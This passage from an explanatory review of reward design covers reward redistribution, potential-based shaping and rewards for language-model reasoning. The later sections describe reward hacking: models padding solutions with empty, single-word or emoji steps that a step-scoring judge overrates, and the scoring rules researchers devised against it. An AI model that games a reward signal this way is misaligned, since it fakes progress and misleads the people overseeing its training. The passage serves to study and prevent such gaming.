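They tested the method on a grid where only the first two of 20 moves affected the reward. An agent that moved up and then right received −50 immediately and 150 at the end. An agent that started any other way received 50 immediately and nothing later. The table gives the average number of episodes agents needed to learn the task, over 100 trials.

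| Method | Episodes |
|---|---|
| RUDDER | 1,049 |
| Look-back advice, the best of the shaping methods | 35,852 |
| Potential-based shaping, best version | 170,455 |
| Q(λ), which carries rewards back over several steps | 186,874 |

The researchers designed this task to expose the weaknesses of potential-based shaping, so the result shows what redistribution can do under favourable conditions. The advantage was less consistent across 52 Atari video games. Adding RUDDER to PPO raised the final score in 29 games and lowered it in 23, with three training runs per game. In Asterix, the final score rose from 29,513 to 102,930, while in Asteroids the average score during training fell from 22,065 to 4,905.

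The method helped where a necessary action had no immediate reward, such as surfacing for oxygen in the submarine game Seaquest. Most failures came from the prediction network. It learned too slowly in Breakout, and in Hero it produced rewards for events that didn't matter. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warned that the method may not be worthwhile when rewards aren't delayed, since training the network takes extra time.

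Later methods used simpler ways to divide the return among steps. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several of them. One learns a reward for each state and action so that the rewards in an episode add up to its return. Another, IRCR, spreads the return evenly over all steps, and a third fits the rewards using random parts of each episode to save computation. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that such methods assume a sum of separate rewards can approximate the return. If the approximation is poor and is not corrected, the new rewards don't add up to the original return, and the guarantee about the best policy no longer applies.

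In teams, the designer also has to decide which agent earned the reward. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides one final reward among agents and time steps, using potential-based shaping so that the division doesn't change which policies are best.

Some recent work tries to identify the decisive actions directly. Selvakumar (2026, *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*) compared RUDDER with a method that uses a statistical test to find which parts of the state an agent's actions control, then assigns the whole return to the decisions that changed those parts. In a simulated watch-repair business, one decision at the start determined a return that arrived 50 steps later. The new method learned the task in an average of 1,532 episodes over 20 training runs, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. The method is particularly well suited to tasks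 with a single decisive action, like this one, and its test needs a state with only a few components.

Language models also face long delays, since the reward for a correct answer may follow thousands of words of reasoning. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER to this case by dividing the reasoning into segments. Researchers usually train these models without discounting, which RUDDER's guarantee requires. The method measures how much each segment changes the probability that the model assigns to a known correct answer and solution, rather than training a separate network. This measurement can be misleading when a problem has several very different solutions, because a segment that leads towards a valid alternative may make the known solution less likely.

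## Rewards for progress, and how to add them without changing the best behaviour

A designer can make a distant goal easier to find by rewarding the agent whenever it gets closer. But the agent may then repeat the same progress and never reach the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward each time it headed towards the goal again.

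### How circling becomes profitable

The corridor shows the same effect. Suppose that each step to the right earns 0.5, a step to the left costs nothing, and the goal and the pit still give +1 and −1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that paces between cells 2 and 3 earns 0.5 on every second step, for a return of

0.5 + 0.9² × 0.5 + 0.9⁴ × 0.5 + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.81) = 2.63

The direct route earns 1.72 for progress and 0.73 for the goal, or 2.45 in total. The agent gets a higher return, 3.08, if it walks to cell 5, one step from the goal, and paces there.

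A smaller bonus can be harmless. In cell 5, finishing is worth 1 + b, where b is the bonus for a step to the right, and turning back and pacing forever is worth 0.9b/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74b. Pacing is better only if b exceeds about 0.27. But the designer needs to know the layout and the discount factor to work out this limit, and few real tasks are simple enough for that.

An exact fix has to take discounting into account. Without discounting, subtracting 0.5 for each step to the left makes the rewards around any loop add up to zero. With γ = 0.9, however, a step right followed by a step left still earns 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.05, because the penalty comes one step later than the reward.

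### Rewarding the change in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward, and gave a form that avoids them. The designer assigns each state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*. This might be higher for states closer to the goal, or rise with each subgoal the agent has reached. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the shaping reward

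F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in addition to the task reward. For a path that starts in s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the episode ends in a state with zero potential, the sum is −Φ(s₀). If the episode never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, so the sum is also −Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so the best policy remains the same.

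In the corridor, the potential is 0.5 times the cell number, except at the goal and the pit, where it is zero. The start therefore has a potential of 1, and cell 5 has a potential of 2.5. The table compares this potential with the one-sided bonus.

| Path from the start | Task reward only | With +0.5 per step right | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.729 | 2.449 | −0.271 |
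| One step left, then to the goal | 0.590 | 2.433 | −0.410 |
| Straight into the pit | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| Back and forth between cells 2 and 3 for ever | 0 | 2.632 | −1 |

Every return in the last column is exactly 1 lower than in the first. The agent gets 0.35 for stepping from cell 2 to cell 3 and loses 0.6 for stepping back, so each loop gives it a net reward of 0.35 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.19.

With negative potentials, a loop can earn positive shaping rewards without giving the agent any advantage over the direct route. If Φ is minus the number of steps to the goal, the same loop earns 0.76, and pacing forever earns 4 in shaping rewards. The direct route also earns 4, plus 0.729 from the task. Every path collects the same shaping total, so circling only delays reaching the goal.

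### The conditions behind the guarantee

Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping is *sufficient* to preserve the best behaviour. Whatever the environment and the task reward, a policy that is best with the shaping is also best without it. They also proved that it is *necessary*, in a weaker sense. Any shaping reward that isn't potential-based changes the best policy for some combination of environment and task reward, but it may still leave the best policy unchanged in the designer's own environment. For example, a bonus of 0.1 per step to the right isn't potential-based, yet the direct route through the corridor remains best. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended the result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies of a given task.

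The discount factor in the shaping formula must match the one the agent uses, as *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) points out. If a designer leaves it out and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent receives an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) on every step. With γ = 0.99, that is 1 per cent of the new state's potential. Such a small reward may do no harm, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the best behaviour stays the same.

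The potential must also be zero wherever an episode ends. On each step, the formula subtracts the potential it added on the step before. The last state has no next step, so any potential it has stays in the return. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credit the zero-potential condition to a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ.

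If every cell of the corridor, including the goal and the pit, has a potential of 20, each step gives 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2. This is the same per-step penalty that earlier made the pit a better choice than the goal. If the goal and the pit have zero potential instead, the final step gives 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20. Every path then loses the same discounted total of 20, so the goal is best again. The final reward that cancels a constant per-step reward comes from applying this rule to a constant potential.

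Müller and Kudenko also apply the rule to time limits, which is correct if training treats the limit as a real ending. If training treats the run as unfinished, the last state should keep its potential, because the value estimate for that state already accounts for the potential.

### Why shaping works like a head start

Shaping rewards help even though they always add up to the same amount, because the agent doesn't know the total in advance and learns from each reward as it arrives. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards; the other doesn't, but its initial estimate for every action in state s is higher by Φ(s). The paper shows that, given the same experience, the two agents change their estimates by the same amounts.

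In the corridor, suppose α is 0.5 and both agents begin by stepping from cell 2 to cell 3. The shaped agent starts with an estimate of 0, receives a reward of 0.35, and raises its estimate to 0.175. The other agent starts with estimates of 1 for cell 2 and 1.5 for cell 3. Its target is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so its estimate for cell 2 also rises by 0.175, from 1 to 1.175.

The second agent's estimates are higher by the same amount for every action in a state, so the differences between actions are the same for both agents. Most common rules for choosing actions, including ε-greedy, depend only on these differences, so under these rules the two agents behave identically. Wiewiora concluded that a designer whose program keeps a table of estimates can start them at the potentials instead of shaping. A neural network is harder to initialise this way, so shaping may still be useful there.

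The equivalence also explains how shaping can slow learning. Koenig and Simmons found that an agent with low initial estimates may need exponentially many steps to reach a goal for the first time. A poorly chosen potential has the same effect. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites work on ε-greedy agents showing that learning speed depends on how optimistic the initial estimates are relative to the potentials. It also cites a proof that some kinds of shaping speed up agents that learn a model of their environment.

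### Choosing the size of the potential

The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, proved that every best action then has an expected immediate reward of zero, and every other action has a negative one. In the corridor, a step from cell 3 to cell 4 gives 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and a step back to cell 2 gives 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154. The agent can therefore recognise a mistake immediately. Finding these values would mean solving the task, so Zou and colleagues trained a network to estimate them from similar tasks.

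Even this ideal potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko tested it on a 25 × 25 grid with a reward only at the goal. Agents whose estimates started at −1 or 1 failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps. Those that started at 0 learned quickly but took longer to become reliable, and those that started 0.01 away from zero avoided this problem. Müller and Kudenko reason that the best starting value is just below zero, because the first good action the agent tries then stands out immediately, as its estimate rises while the estimates for bad actions fall.

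More generally, an action's estimate rises after the first attempt only if

task reward + F > (1 − γ) × initial estimate

Suppose the corridor gives a reward of −1 per step and all estimates start at zero. A step from cell 2 to cell 3 gives −1 + 0.35 = −0.65, so the agent lowers its estimate for a move in the right direction. Müller and Kudenko fix this by adding the same constant to the potential of every state except the end states. Here, a constant of −10 adds 1 to the reward on every step except the last. The step to cell 3 now gives 0.35 and the step back gives −0.6, as the designer intended. The best policy is the same throughout.

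Multiplying the potential by a constant can't replace this shift, and a large potential can steer the agent away from the goal early in learning. With the potential of 2.5 in cell 5, the agent receives 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 when it reaches the goal. The direct route is still best, but if the agent's estimates start at zero, its first success lowers its estimate for the final step below zero. It then has to explore until it learns that turning back is worth even less, −1.69. Müller and Kudenko's conditions would keep every potential in this task between 0 and 1, so 0.1 per cell would be a better choice than 0.5.

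Shaping can also penalise progress made in very small steps. If the potential Φ is positive, the agent earns a positive shaping reward only when the potential rises by more than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 50, an improvement of 0.5 still gives a small negative reward. If the potential is negative, the agent can earn a positive reward for slipping back a little. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially.

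Tests of the shift used five training runs per setting on a grid where agents had 250,000 steps to learn. With a reward only at the goal, agents learned the best route only when the shift matched their initial estimates. With a reward of −1 per step, the matching shift gave mixed results, and in some runs the agent kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time. The shift had made the potentials strongly negative, so resetting the potential to zero at the time limit produced a large reward. Treating timed-out episodes as unfinished would avoid this.

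The researchers also trained neural networks on two standard control tasks, with ten runs per setting. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill and each step gives a reward of -1, only agents with a shift of 0 or 1 per step solved the task reliably, and a shift of 1 worked best. In Cart Pole, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, shaping sped up learning if the shift was zero or negative, but agents with a positive shift learned almost nothing.

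### Potentials that change, and a repair that failed

A designer may want to revise the potential during training, for instance as the agent's value estimates improve. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the best policy stays the same if each potential carries the time at which the agent reached the state:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

Suppose the agent enters cell 3 when the cell's potential is 1.5, and the program then raises that potential to 3. On the next step, the program must subtract the 1.5 it added before, not 3, so that the middle terms still cancel. However, shaping with a changing potential no longer works like a fixed set of initial estimates, so Wiewiora's result doesn't apply.

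People often find it easier to give advice about actions, such as "move right or down", than to score states. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for turning any such advice into potential-based shaping. The program learns a potential Φ(s, a) for each state and action by treating the advice, with its sign reversed, as a reward. Once Φ has settled, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice on average. The researchers claimed that the best policy would not change if all potentials started at zero.

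Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. If the sum begins at time t, the middle terms cancel and leave −Φₜ(s, a), the negative of the potential at that time, rather than the initial potential of zero. This term differs between actions. Suppose going right is worth 1, going left is worth 0.9, and bad advice has given left a potential of −1 and right a potential of 0. With shaping, left appears to be worth 1.9 and right still appears to be worth 1, so the agent goes left.

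They confirmed this on a 2 × 2 grid with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. The agent never settled on the best route, even with more exploration. Adding the current potential back before choosing an action restored the best policy, but even with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one that received no advice. The potentials had become more negative after the program used them for shaping, so adding the latest ones back penalised the recommended actions.

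Their alternative, *policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns one set of estimates from the task reward and another from the advice, then combines them when it chooses an action. The weight on the advice falls to zero during training. Good advice sped up learning on a 20 × 20 grid and in Cart Pole, and bad advice didn't stop the agent from finding the best route on the small grid. But the researchers tuned how fast the weight fell, and on the small grid they chose a fast decline for bad advice and a slow one for good advice, which someone who can't judge the advice beforehand couldn't do.

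*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Bahrpeyma (2026), lists as an unresolved question how the speed at which shaping changes relates to how stably the agent learns.

### Bonuses that depend on the action

Potential-based shaping keeps the best policy by making the total shaping reward independent of what the agent does. This condition is stricter than necessary. For example, if one action is worth 10 and another 5, a bonus of 3 for the second action raises its value to 8, so the first is still best.

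*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADOPS, a method built on this idea. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. If the task estimates rate an action worse than the current policy, ADOPS lowers the action's bonus just enough to keep it worse overall. If they rate the action at least as good, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary to keep it at least as good overall. It leaves all other bonuses unchanged. The proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy that changing one action in one state would clearly improve.

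The researchers tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are extremely rare, using a novelty bonus called random network distillation (RND). Earlier methods for preserving the best policy did worse than the plain bonus:

- One method subtracts all the bonuses at the end of the episode and never earned any points. To cancel a bonus from 1,000 steps earlier with γ = 0.99, it has to subtract about 23,000 times the original amount.
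- A more general version, which can subtract each bonus one step later, also scored significantly below the plain bonus.
- PIES did well at first, but its score dropped as the weight on the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and it never recovered.

All versions of ADOPS beat these methods. The best version, which phases in the corrections during training, also beat the plain bonus, with 20 runs for each and a p-value of 0.038. This evidence is modest because it comes from a single game and the researchers compared several versions. The value estimates are also least accurate early in training, when an agent most needs the bonus.

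### Humanoids and planning problems

The theorem concerns the best policy, but a practical learner may settle for a worse one, and shaping can affect which one it reaches. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, using a simulated humanoid that had to run at commanded speeds. They trained it ten times with each of three sets of rewards. The first set contained only task rewards and penalties for things such as effort and falling. The second also rewarded the robot directly for an upright torso, a height of 0.6 metres and a regular leg posture. The third used the same three terms as potentials, so the robot earned reward for improving its posture.

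All three sets led to similar performance within 1,000 training updates. Potential-based shaping was slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher task score. Its results also varied less between runs (a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping). Without any shaping, the robot ran with its legs turned inward and often fell on fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this.

The two methods differed more when Jeon and colleagues multiplied the weight of each shaping term by factors from 0.1 to 10, with potential-based shaping much less sensitive to the change. When direct shaping had a high weight, the robot improved its posture but ran worse. Rewarding an upright torso was the most harmful, since a running body naturally leans and sways. At the normal weights, the robot's average height was 0.596 metres with direct shaping, close to the target, and 0.639 metres with potential-based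 shaping.

These results don't test the theorem exactly. The researchers used a discount factor of 1 in the shaping formula and 0.99 for learning, because matching values made training unstable. By the earlier calculation, 1 per cent of each direct reward remained, so even tenfold weights left only a tenth of the nominal potential as a direct reward, which helps explain why the weights mattered so little. A designer who makes the same change loses the formal guarantee but still removes most of the incentive to collect the shaping reward for its own sake.

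In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) compared rewards on nine kinds of problem from a 2023 planning competition, such as stacking blocks and transporting packages. They trained PPO three times with each reward and counted the problems it solved. The terminal reward is the number of subgoals met at the end of the plan. The progress reward is the change in that number at each step. The potential-based reward adds to the terminal reward a shaping term based on an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal.

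| Problems solved | Terminal | Progress | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 62.9% | 60.7% | 70.2% |
| Rovers | 56.4% | 52.0% | 60.7% |
| Ferry | 7.4% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Miconic (lifts) | 11.5% | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Average over all nine | 40.4% | 39.5% | 41.6% |

Potential-based shaping solved more problems than the terminal reward in five of the nine domains and fewer in the other four. The average gain was small, at 1.2 percentage points over three runs, and Shuhailo and colleagues limit their conclusions to this algorithm and these problems. They trained and tested on the same problems, so the figures don't measure performance on new ones.

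The similar results for terminal and progress rewards are not very surprising, because without discounting both rewards rank plans identically. The progress rewards add up to the number of subgoals met at the end minus the number met at the start, and the starting number is the same for every plan. Only the timing of the rewards differs, as with reward redistribution.

Potential-based shaping often produced much longer plans, while the progress reward gave some of the shortest. The theorem allows this because an undiscounted terminal reward gives a plan of 2,000 steps the same return as a plan of 100 if both meet all the subgoals, and shaping keeps the two equal. A designer who wants short plans has to include that preference in the task reward. The most direct way is to subtract a constant on every step, but in this study that slightly reduced the share of problems solved, to 39.1 per cent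 with the terminal reward and 38.6 per cent with the progress reward.

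## Final-answer and step-by-step rewards for language models

When a language model solves a maths problem, the designer can reward only the final answer, which is a sparse reward, or also reward the steps along the way. Rewards for steps give more guidance, but they require a judge that can tell a good step from a bad one, and the model may learn to write steps that the judge scores highly instead of solving the problem.

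### How a model learns from checked answers

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Each token is an action, and the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The episode ends when the model finishes its answer or reaches a length limit. Researchers also use larger units. A reasoning *step* is usually a line or a paragraph, and a *turn* is one exchange between the model and a tool, such as a search engine.

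The simplest reward comes from a rule. For a maths problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs a set of tests. Researchers call these *verifiable rewards*. Designers often subtract a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, write the result as

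correct(s) − β log[π(s)/π_ref(s)]

Here correct(s) is 1 if solution s is correct and 0 if it isn't, π(s) is the probability that the model now gives s, π_ref(s) is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty. If training has made a solution twice as likely, the penalty is 0.69β.

PPO needs a second network to estimate values. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, replaces that network with a comparison. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

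A = (reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With eight answers and rewards of 1 or 0, the advantages are as follows.

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
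| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

A rare success therefore has a large effect. But all tokens in an answer share one advantage, so when a correct answer includes a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too.

### When every sample fails

The last row of the table shows the language-model version of the exploration problem. *Demystifying OPD* (2026) points out that a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong produces no effective update but still takes computing time to generate. If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, eight samples all fail with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92 per cent.

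| Success rate | Mixed groups with 8 samples | Mixed groups with 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 47.4% |

Larger groups help, but at a success rate of 1 per cent the model needs 230 samples for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. Choosing problems of suitable difficulty takes less computation. In *ACE-SQL*, Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn questions into database queries. They first trained it on worked examples, which raised its accuracy on the BIRD Dev benchmark from 54.2 to 63.6 per cent. The model then wrote 16 queries for each of 5,637 hard questions, and the researchers kept the 2,913 for which between 2 and 14 queries were correct.

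DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, filters during training instead. It keeps drawing new questions until every group in the batch contains both correct and incorrect answers. Both filters avoid computing updates that would change nothing, but neither helps the model with a question it never gets right.

### Judging answers and judging steps

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, while a *process reward* scores each intermediate step. Most steps have no answer key, so process rewards usually come from a second network, called a process reward model. It learns from steps that people have marked as right or wrong, or from automatic labels. One way to label a step automatically is to have a model complete the solution from that step many times and count how often it reaches the correct answer.

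Early comparisons seemed to favour judging steps. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that feedback on final answers and on steps led to similar numbers of wrong answers on primary-school word problems, but models trained only on final answers more often reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of steps in solutions to harder problems. A reward model trained on these judgements picked a correct solution from 1,860 candidates for 78 per cent of problems, compared with 72 per cent for a model trained on final answers.

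But choosing among finished solutions is an easier test for a judge than training a model, because the solutions are fixed, while a model in training produces more of whatever the judge overrates.

In 2025, DeepSeek trained its R1 model with rule-based rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. The company argued that a learned reward model is prone to reward hacking in large training runs and that retraining it takes extra resources. It added that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, that labelling them automatically gave unsatisfactory results, and that human labelling doesn't scale.

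Many published systems from 2026 also rely on rules. Chen and colleagues run each query and compare its result with the correct one, and other researchers wrote programs to check puzzle solutions in generated videos. Some methods combine the two kinds of reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Posterior-GRPO, a code-writing method that makes the reward for good reasoning depend on the result of running the program.

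### Why padding pays

Suppose a process reward model scores each step between 0 and 1, and the designer adds up the scores. Five steps scored 0.9 each earn 4.5, and ten earn 9, so a model can double its reward by padding its solution. A bonus for the correct answer doesn't prevent this. If the designer multiplies the step scores by 0.1 and adds 1 for a correct answer, a correct five-step solution earns 1.45, while a wrong solution with 17 steps scored 0.9 each earns 1.53.

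Gao and colleagues observed this in practice when they used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition maths problems. They compared three rewards: one for a correct answer only, the same reward plus a learned outcome score, and the same reward plus the sum of learned step scores. Neither learned score improved on the correct-answer reward alone. The outcome score made little difference, probably because a learned estimate of correctness adds nothing when the exact result is available.

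Using the sum of the step scores as the reward made the model worse. Its solutions grew longer and contained more steps, until some steps were a single word or an emoji. In one solution, the opening steps only stated an intention, such as to understand the pattern, and scored up to 0.98. Later steps with no content still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The solution's total reward was 146.42, while the reward for a correct answer was 1.

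The researchers then added nonsense steps to correct solutions, or repeated a step from the middle. Both changes raised the total reward far above the original solution's. The reward model had learned to recognise incorrect steps, so it rewarded repeated or empty steps, which aren't incorrect.

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. *Clip* replaces each step's score with

min(score − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. A step that scores above the threshold earns nothing and a weaker step earns a penalty, so extra steps can't raise the total. *Delta* rewards differences between the scores of neighbouring steps, so the middle scores cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and the total stays bounded however many steps the model writes. Both repairs stabilised training in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

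In 2025, Jie Cheng and colleagues proposed judging a solution by its worst step instead. The table compares this with other ways of combining scores, including Clip with a threshold of 0.8.

| Solution | Sum | Average | Clip | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Ten steps at 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Four steps at 0.9, one at 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.76 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
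| Nine steps at 0.9, one at 0.2 | 8.3 | 0.83 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

The flawed ten-step solution has a higher sum than the sound five-step one. Averaging removes the reward for padding a sound solution, but padding a flawed one still raises its average from 0.76 to 0.83. With the worst step or Clip, padding does not change a solution's score.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training collapsed almost at once when the reward was the sum of the step scores. Using the lowest step score instead led to about the same accuracy as rewarding checked final answers, with 30 per cent as many training steps. Also checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems reduced the remaining reward hacking.

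The worst-step rule also has a weakness, because each added step raises the chance that a sound solution gets a low score by mistake. If the reward model wrongly gives a low score to 2 per cent of good steps, a sound five-step solution has a 0.90 probability of avoiding a low score, and a sound 30-step solution has a 0.55 probability. The language model can reduce this risk by writing fewer steps. Clip creates a similar incentive, since a step can lose reward but never gain it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists very few or very short steps among the common forms of reward hacking, along with repetition and reasoning that never reaches a solution.

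*Cliff* (2026) instead uses a judge to look for the first mistake in a wrong solution. Each token of a correct solution has an advantage of A − b, and each token before the first mistake in a wrong solution has an advantage of λA − b. The designer chooses λ, which sets how much credit the tokens before the mistake receive.

Suppose A is 1, b is 0.05, a correct solution has 300 tokens, and the maximum length is 1,000 tokens. The correct solution has a total advantage of 300 × 0.95 = 285. With λ = 0.2, a wrong solution that stays sound until the limit has a total of 1,000 × 0.15 = 150, so the correct one ranks higher. With λ = 0.4, the wrong solution has a total of 350 and ranks above the correct one.

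*Cliff* shows that keeping λ below the ratio of the correct solution's length to the maximum length, here 0.3, is enough to prevent this. A stricter condition, λ ≤ b/A, removes any gain from making the sound part longer. The main experiments use λ = 0, although the paper argues that the stricter condition isn't essential. A longer sound part is a problem only if it is padding, and the judge still has to detect that because no formula based on length can distinguish padding from real reasoning.

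### Long wrong answers

Answers can also grow longer when the reward depends only on correctness. In 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues traced part of this growth to how GRPO averages, first over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers in the group. This divides an answer's advantage among its tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.0058 in a 100-token answer but only −0.00058 in a 1,000-token one. Long wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token than short ones. Among correct answers, the same averaging favors short ones, which get more reinforcement per token.

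*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares GRPO's formula with DAPO's, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Every token then has the same weight, so the 1,000-token wrong answer counts ten times as much as the 100-token one. Liu and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO, also stops dividing by each answer's length, and it stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes such changes as partial fixes that can't adapt to different tasks.

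How much the averaging matters is less clear. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found that, with GRPO's averaging, a small Qwen model's wrong answers were longer than its correct ones. The averaging may not be the cause, because hard problems tend to produce answers that are both longer and more often wrong. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers averaged 295 tokens for a model trained with GRPO and 281 for a baseline, while correct answers averaged about 212 for both. The longer wrong answers fit the theory, but the difference is only 5 per cent and comes from 100 test problems.

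*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect in GRPO is small because updates from correct and wrong answers roughly balance. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that adjusts whole answers rather than single tokens. The balance also depends on how hard the problems are. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025), a hard training set produces more wrong answers, which makes answers longer until the model can solve most of the questions. Researchers sometimes take growing answer length as a sign that a model is learning to reason, but *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that the growth came disproportionately from wrong answers.

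A designer can also penalise length directly. DAPO limits answers to 20,480 tokens and applies no penalty up to 16,384. Between these lengths the penalty rises linearly from 0 to 1, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. This discourages the model from running into the limit but doesn't affect answers of ordinary length.

In GRPO, a length penalty that also applies to wrong answers can reinforce wrong answers for being shorter. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and one is too long, the long answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. DAPO avoids this by discarding groups with no correct answer.

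Chen and colleagues penalised length only in correct outputs. The penalty starts at 512 tokens and reaches 0.5 at the limit of 2,048, so a correct output earns at least 0.5 and a wrong one earns 0 at any length. During reinforcement learning, the average output fell from 1,900 to 930 tokens, while accuracy rose from 63.6 to 65.3 per cent. They did not report a run without the penalty, so other parts of their method may have contributed to the shorter outputs.

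### Sparse and dense rewards compared in 2026

Several papers from 2026 compare rewarding only complete success with giving partial credit, and their results conflict. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate videos that solve puzzles. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed paragraphs from long documents and trained two language models to put them back in order. Chen and colleagues compared rewards for the part of their system that selects database columns.

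| Task | Before reinforcement learning | Success only | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze videos | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree videos | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| Documents, LLaMA model | 58.8 | similar to partial credit | 67.1 |
| Documents, Qwen model | 68.9 | much worse than partial credit | 72.2 |
| Database queries | 63.6% | 65.3% | 62.1% |

The document scores are averages on RULER, a separate test of how well models handle long texts.

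The video puzzles show the effect of the starting success rate most clearly. In FlowFree, the player connects pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill a grid without crossing. Zhu and colleagues used groups of 16 videos. If every FlowFree puzzle had a success rate of 2.4 per cent, all 16 videos would fail in 68 per cent of groups. The real share is probably higher, because successes tend to cluster on a few easy puzzles. On the 1,000 FlowFree test puzzles, the model solved one more after training with the success-only reward and 55 more after training with partial credit. In the maze task, almost every group would contain both successes and failures, so partial credit had little to add.

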